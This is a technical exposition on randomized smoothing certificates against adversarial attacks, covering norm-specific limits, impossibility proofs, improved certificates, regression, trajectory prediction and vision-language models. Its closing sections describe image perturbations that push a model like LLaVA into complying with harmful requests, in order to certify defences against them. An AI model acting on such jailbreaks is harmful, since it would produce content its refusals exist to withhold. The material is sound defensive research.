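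A certificate covers whether small ℓ2 changes can alter the label, not whether the label is right. It also applies to the image the system receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If that image has a certified radius of 1 and the attacker moved it by less than 1, the original would have got the same label. If the attacker moved it further, it may now be in a region where the classifier confidently gives a wrong label. The certified radius there can be large, so a large radius is no evidence that an image is genuine.

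Many changes that hardly matter to a person are far larger than the certified radii, few of which reach 3 on ImageNet. If a photograph has a sharp black-and-white edge 100 pixels long, shifting the photograph sideways by one pixel changes 300 numbers along that edge by 1 each, which gives an ℓ2 length of 17.3. A sticker of 20 × 20 pixels that changes each number by 0.5 has the same length.

### Small changes to every pixel

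An attack that changes each of an image's d numbers by α has an ℓ2 length of α√d, so an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. For r = 0.5, this is 2.3 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 steps on a 224 × 224 colour photograph. An 8-bit image can't store a third of a step, so on the photograph the certificate covers no attack that changes every number. Even a radius of 3.0, which Cohen and colleagues certified for 12% of ImageNet photographs, guarantees only about 2 steps.

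Covering the common budget of 8 steps on such a photograph would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 draws, the radius is at most 3.81σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, tested an easier target, 2 steps on CIFAR-10. They combined Gaussian noise of 0.12 with a TRADES penalty, and certified 62.6% of pictures with a clean accuracy of 78.8%. The SmoothAdv method of Salman and colleagues certified 60.8%, and the other methods in the comparison certified 54% or less.

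Cohen and colleagues suspected that noise from other distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms. In 2020, three papers proved that no distribution can do much better than Gaussian noise against ℓ∞ attacks if the certificate uses only the label probabilities.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave the shortest proof, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. They assume that the noise on each number in the image is independent and follows the same symmetric distribution, with standard deviation σ. A certificate has to hold for every base classifier, so one bad example limits it. In this example there are two labels, and the base classifier adds up all the numbers in the image and answers "cat" if the total is below a threshold. The threshold is s above the total for the original image.

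The noise in the total has variance dσ². Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, and with the symmetry of the noise it gives

$$1-p_1=\Pr[\text{total noise}>s]\le\frac{d\sigma^2}{2s^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s\le\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{2(1-p_1)}}$$

An attacker who raises every number by α adds dα to the total, which changes the winning label once dα exceeds s. No certificate based on p₁ can therefore allow an α larger than

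$$\frac sd\le\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2d\,(1-p_1)}}$$

At p₁ = 0.99 this limit is 7.1σ/√d. Gaussian noise already certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3σ/√d, so a better distribution with the same σ could improve the radius by a factor of three at most, however large the image. Some distributions are much worse. Kumar and colleagues prove that the radius for uniform noise is below 3.5σ/d.

Blum and colleagues drop the assumption of independence and allow any noise distribution that is the same for every image. Their proof finds at least d/2 directions, all at right angles to each other, in which an attacker can move by changing about half the numbers or more by exactly α. Each of these moves is small in the ℓ∞ norm but has an ℓ2 length of at least α√(d/2). The noise has to hide all of them, so it must be widely spread in every one of these directions. If the certificate must hold whenever the leading label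 is ahead by more than γ, the average variance of the noise per number is at least

$$\frac{\alpha^2 d}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma^2}$$

They conclude that noise will eventually drown out the image as d grows. But the constant of 800 makes the theorem weak at ordinary sizes. For a photograph, a budget of 8 steps and a lead of 0.5, it requires σ to be at least 0.6, whereas Gaussian noise would need a σ of 18. (Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise their constants.)

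*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general result. It lets the noise vary from image to image, but if two images are at least 1 apart in the attacker's norm, some test must be able to tell their noisy copies apart better than chance by a fixed margin. Under this condition the ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii cannot grow with d.

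The condition is quite strict for ℓ∞, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild. Two photographs are 1 apart in that norm if a single pixel changes from black to white, which a classifier of cats and dogs doesn't need to notice. Cats and dogs differ in thousands of pixels, and a larger image has more of them to average over. In their own experiment, for example, Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels across to 48 and 64, raised σ in proportion from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and got similar curves of certified accuracy at all three sizes. Higher resolution therefore need not reduce the ℓ∞ radius if the developer raises the noise to match, but it doesn't increase the radius either.

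The ℓ2 radius does not have this problem. A bound by Wu and colleagues limits it to 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the limit is about 5σ for any image size. But *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites this bound as evidence that the ℓ2 radius also shrinks as 1/√d.

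### Using more than the vote shares

The impossibility results don't apply to a certificate that uses more information about the base classifier. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) also measure how fast the leading label's share changes as the image moves. They don't need access to the network's internals, because the gradient of the share is the average of the noise over all draws, counting draws that got another label as zero, divided by σ².

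Knowing the gradient helps because the worst-case classifier in Cohen and colleagues' proof has a flat boundary, which makes the share change as fast as possible. A measured gradient smaller than that classifier's rules it out. When the gradient is zero, the worst case becomes a slab between two parallel planes with the image in the middle. For two labels, the radius then rises from 0.25σ to 0.68σ at p₁ = 0.6, but only from 2.33σ to 2.58σ at p₁ = 0.99. A large gradient leaves the ℓ2 radius almost unchanged but extends the certified region in other directions.

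Mohapatra and colleagues report large gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against ℓ1 attacks and against ℓ2 attacks on a single colour channel, but small gains against general ℓ2 attacks. The gradient has one component for each number in the image, so a simple estimate of its length would take far too many draws, and they had to design better estimators. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proves limits on how much gradient information can help.

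Higher derivatives would give the certificate more information. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that all the derivatives at one point together determine a Gaussian-smoothed classifier everywhere. Knowing these derivatives would therefore give the classifier's exact safe region for every norm when certification requires more than half the vote. Nobody can estimate them all, but the result proves that the ℓ∞ barrier comes from the limited information the certificate uses.

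*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a second vote under different noise. The classifier's answer still comes from the first vote, and the second only provides evidence about where the errors lie. For example, the second vote can use only the shorter noise vectors. If the label is right on nearly all of these, the errors must be far from the image, so an attack has to be longer to reach them.

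For this method they replace ordinary Gaussian noise, which in many dimensions nearly always has a length close to σ√d, with a generalised Gaussian whose lengths vary more. Suppose the base classifier makes no errors at all on some fixed share of the noise, taking the shortest vectors first. Li and colleagues prove that for large enough d the ℓ2 radius is then at least

$$0.02\,\sigma\sqrt d$$

This corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ for an image of any size, so under this assumption the barrier disappears. But the constant is small. If the theorem already holds at these sizes, it gives an ℓ2 radius of 1.1σ for a CIFAR-10 picture, which is less than an ordinary certificate gives at p₁ = 0.99, and 7.8σ for a 224 × 224 photograph. Sampling can't confirm that a network makes no errors in a region, but the certificates are computed from confidence bounds on the two votes and don't need the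 assumption, which only predicts how large the radius will be. With 100,000 draws, Li and colleagues certified larger radii than the standard method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Blum and colleagues suggested reducing the number of dimensions instead. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) does this by projecting the image onto a low-dimensional space and smoothing there. Changes perpendicular to that space then have no effect, so the certified region becomes much larger. But this may not help against the worst ℓ∞ attack. If the projection keeps the direction of overall brightness, an attacker who brightens every pixel by α still moves the projected image by the full α√d.

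### Keeping only valid copies

Noise can make a valid input invalid, and a developer who knows which inputs are valid may want to discard the invalid copies before the vote. The usual formula can then give a false radius, but Khilji and colleagues work out when it is still safe to use.

It is safe if the set of valid inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 form such a set, but discarding copies is impractical for them. At σ = 0.25, even a uniformly grey CIFAR-10 picture would keep all 3,072 numbers in range only about once in 10⁶² draws. Clipping each out-of-range value to 0 or 1 is simpler, and the ordinary certificate covers it because clipping is the first step of the base classifier.

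For other sets, KL and Rényi divergence are useful again. Khilji and colleagues show that if the surviving noise varies no more than the original noise in any direction, wherever the centre is, the divergences between the two clouds of surviving copies stay within the usual Gaussian limits. The Rényi certificate then applies directly to the vote shares among the survivors. They tested this on 2,000 pictures from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set, with σ = 0.25 and a filter that kept only copies in one of two narrow bands along a chosen direction. The table shows how many pictures each method certified with the correct label.

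| Method | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, probability of survival and label together | 725 | 0 |
| Filtered, Rényi divergence | 892 | 381 |
| Ordinary smoothing without a filter | 948 | 529 |

Rényi divergence gave a much better certificate for the filtered classifier, but ordinary smoothing did better still. Filtering therefore does not get around the ℓ∞ barrier. These results matter to developers who must filter for another reason.

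### Noise for other kinds of change

An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. Uniform noise between −λ and λ on each number suits it well, and the proof is short. The noisy copies fill a cube of side 2λ, and an attack δ shifts the cube. The part of the cube that no longer overlaps is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of its volume, so the leading label loses at most that share of the vote. With two labels, the answer can't change while

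$$\|\delta\|_1<2\lambda\big(p_1-\tfrac12\big)$$

For the same standard deviation, this radius is larger than the Laplace radius when p₁ is below about 0.94, and smaller above that. Yang and colleagues prove that noise with cube-shaped contours is best for ℓ1 when the vote is close. In their experiments, uniform noise also gave the highest certified accuracy at every radius. The table gives certified accuracy at the best noise level for each entry. The Laplace results use the method of Teng and colleagues.

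| ℓ1 radius | ImageNet, Laplace | ImageNet, uniform | CIFAR-10, Laplace | CIFAR-10, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 55% | 61% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 49% | 39% | 59% |
| 2.0 | 26% | 42% | 16% | 43% |
| 4.0 | 14% | 25% | 3% | 18% |

Adding stability training raised the ImageNet figure at radius 4.0 from 25% to 39%. This radius still covers only small changes to an image, since an ℓ1 length of 4.0 is enough to change only four pixel values from black to white, or about a thousand by one step.

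An ℓ0 budget limits how many pixels the attacker may change, but not by how much. Adding Gaussian noise is of little use against a pixel that can take any value. Lee and colleagues showed in 2019 that discrete noise can certify a classifier against such attacks. In a simple version, the noise keeps each pixel with probability 0.2 and otherwise replaces it with a random value. If the attacker changes three pixels, the noise replaces all three 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time, and the attack then has no effect. The leading label therefore loses at most 49 percentage points of the vote, so it keeps its majority if it started with over 99%. The random-draw certificates against poisoned training data use the same argument.

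For rotations, the developer can rotate the image by a random angle instead of adding noise to its pixels. If the angle is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10°, an attacker who rotates the image by θ only shifts the centre of that distribution, and the usual formula with p₁ = 0.9 certifies rotations of up to 12.8°. The attack has one dimension, so the number of pixels doesn't matter. Rotating a digital image twice isn't quite the same as rotating it once by the total angle, because each rotation interpolates between pixels, so a sound certificate has to allow for that error. Fischer, Baader and Vechev extended smoothing to geometric changes in 2020. Each of these certificates covers only its own kind of attack, so a classifier certified for rotations may still fail on a small ℓ2 change.

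### Numbers and paths

When the output is a number, the system can't take a majority vote, but it can average its outputs over noisy copies of the input. The worst-case formula for Gaussian noise applies to any bounded average. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the next car, between 0 and 100 metres, and its average estimate under noise is 20 metres. An attack half as long as σ could raise the average to at most 37 metres. The bound is loose because it allows for a few outputs near 100 metres.

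The median is less sensitive. After the same attack, the new median must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original noisy outputs. If these are 19 and 21 metres, the attack cannot move the median outside that narrow range. Chiang and colleagues used median smoothing in 2020 to certify object detectors, which output box coordinates.

In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) applied averaging to self-driving cars, which predict where other vehicles will go from their recent movements. Another driver could cause a bad prediction by moving slightly oddly. The attacks changed the other vehicle's past path by up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre, using accelerations and turns that a real car could make. The defence added noise to either the recorded positions or the driver's control inputs,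 and averaged 20 predictions.

They tested two prediction models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, on a driving-simulator dataset and on recordings of German roundabouts. The table gives the average error in metres on the roundabout recordings, with noise of 0.25 metres.

| Model and defence | No attack | Attack of 0.25 m | Attack of 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, no noise | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| Trajectron++, noise on positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
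| Trajectron++, noise on controls, also in training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| ADAPT, no noise | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| ADAPT, noise on controls | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing consistently improves robustness with little or no loss of accuracy. But on the roundabouts, Trajectron++'s error without an attack roughly tripled. The effect of smoothing also depends heavily on the choice of noise. Adding noise of 1 metre to the controls, without retraining, raised Trajectron++'s error under the smallest attack from 4.99 to 10.60 metres. In the simulator, the best setting for the same model and attack reduced the error only from 0.66 to 0.64.

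These results come without certificates. Schumann and colleagues leave to future work whether an existing theorem for smoothed regression gives useful limits here. They also don't describe an attack that averages its gradients over the noise, the method that broke many earlier randomised defences, so a better attack might do more damage. Averaging the predictions is also risky when there are two likely outcomes, because if half the predictions are for a left turn and half for a right turn, their average is to go straight on.

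### Free text

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in sentences. Two noisy copies of the image rarely produce exactly the same words, so treating each text as a label would leave no majority. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds an oracle, a second model that sorts the answers into classes. The oracle can classify an answer as harmful or harmless, match it to one of a robot's possible actions, or group it with earlier answers that mean the same thing. The method adds noise to the image, keeps the question fixed, and counts the answers in each class.

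If the oracle is a fixed program, Cohen and colleagues' theorem already covers the model and the oracle together, and guarantees the oracle's majority verdict. The oracle's mistakes matter only if we want a guarantee about what the answers really are. Seferis and colleagues assume two classes and an oracle that is wrong at the same rate e in both directions. If the true share of harmless answers is p, the oracle then reports a share of

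$$q=p(1-e)+(1-p)e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

With q = 0.90 and e = 0.05, p is 0.94. Under this assumption, the oracle's mistakes make a clear majority look smaller than it is. Seferis and colleagues conclude that q is safe to use whenever it exceeds ½, even if e is unknown, as long as e is below ½.

The conclusion fails if the oracle's mistakes are mainly in one direction. Suppose 45% of the answers are harmless, and the oracle labels all of these harmless, along with 20% of the harmful ones. It then labels 56% of all answers harmless, and the procedure certifies a harmless majority that doesn't exist. If we know only that the error rate is at most e in each direction, the safe value is (q − e)/(1 − e), which is 0.89 in the first example.

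Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with σ = 0.5. Earlier attackers had altered images to make such models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. A certificate here means no image change within the radius can turn a majority of refusals into a majority of harmful answers. The average certified radius was similar to those of image classifiers. Some requests had no certificate because the model mostly complied under noise alone.

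Each draw requires a whole written answer, so the number of draws matters more than for a classifier. Seferis and colleagues derive an approximation for the share of the ideal average radius that n draws achieve, assuming that p₁ is above 0.7 for nearly all inputs:

$$1-\frac{1.64\,z}{\sqrt n}$$

Here z depends on the permitted error rate, and is 3.29 for η = 0.001. The formula gives 46% for 100 draws, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. In the experiment, 100 draws gave about half the radius of 10,000 draws and lost about 15% of the certified accuracy. Seferis and colleagues describe the loss from using 100 to 1,000 times fewer draws as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with losing half the radius. Using fewer draws does save time, though. On four graphics cards, 100 draws took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38, compared with about 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer.

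### KL divergence between whole texts

A language model that samples its words is already a randomised classifier with a vast number of labels, one for each possible text. We could therefore drop the oracle and measure the KL divergence between the distributions of whole texts before and after an attack. It splits into a sum over the words:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb E_{w\sim P}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid w_{<t})\,\big\|\,Q(\cdot\mid w_{<t})\big)$$

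where w is a text drawn from P and w_{<t} is the part before word t. The model computes the probabilities for each next word anyway, so for one particular attack this is easy to estimate.

KL divergence is far too sensitive as a measure of damage. A divergence of 0.01 per word adds up to 5 over 500 words, where Pinsker's inequality gives no guarantee. It also counts changes of wording as much as changes of meaning. If a model always refuses with one sentence before the attack and always with a different one afterwards, the divergence is infinite although nothing harmful has happened. An estimate from the attacks that someone has tried also doesn't bound the divergence under other attacks, and KL penalties in training have the same problem.

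The KL divergence between the noisy images avoids these problems. By the data processing inequality, the divergence between the output texts can't exceed it, however long the texts are. If the model answers from one noisy copy, the exact Gaussian bound also applies to harmful answers, just as it does to a classifier's errors. An attack of length σ/2 on the image can then raise a 1% rate of harmful answers to at most 3.4%. This holds for any fixed definition of "harmful", and we need the oracle only to measure the original 1%.

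The guarantee covers changes to the image but not to the wording of the question. Words have no obvious counterpart to Gaussian noise. Seferis and colleagues suggest adding noise to the vectors that represent words inside the model, but finding a suitable distribution of noisy prompts remains an open problem.
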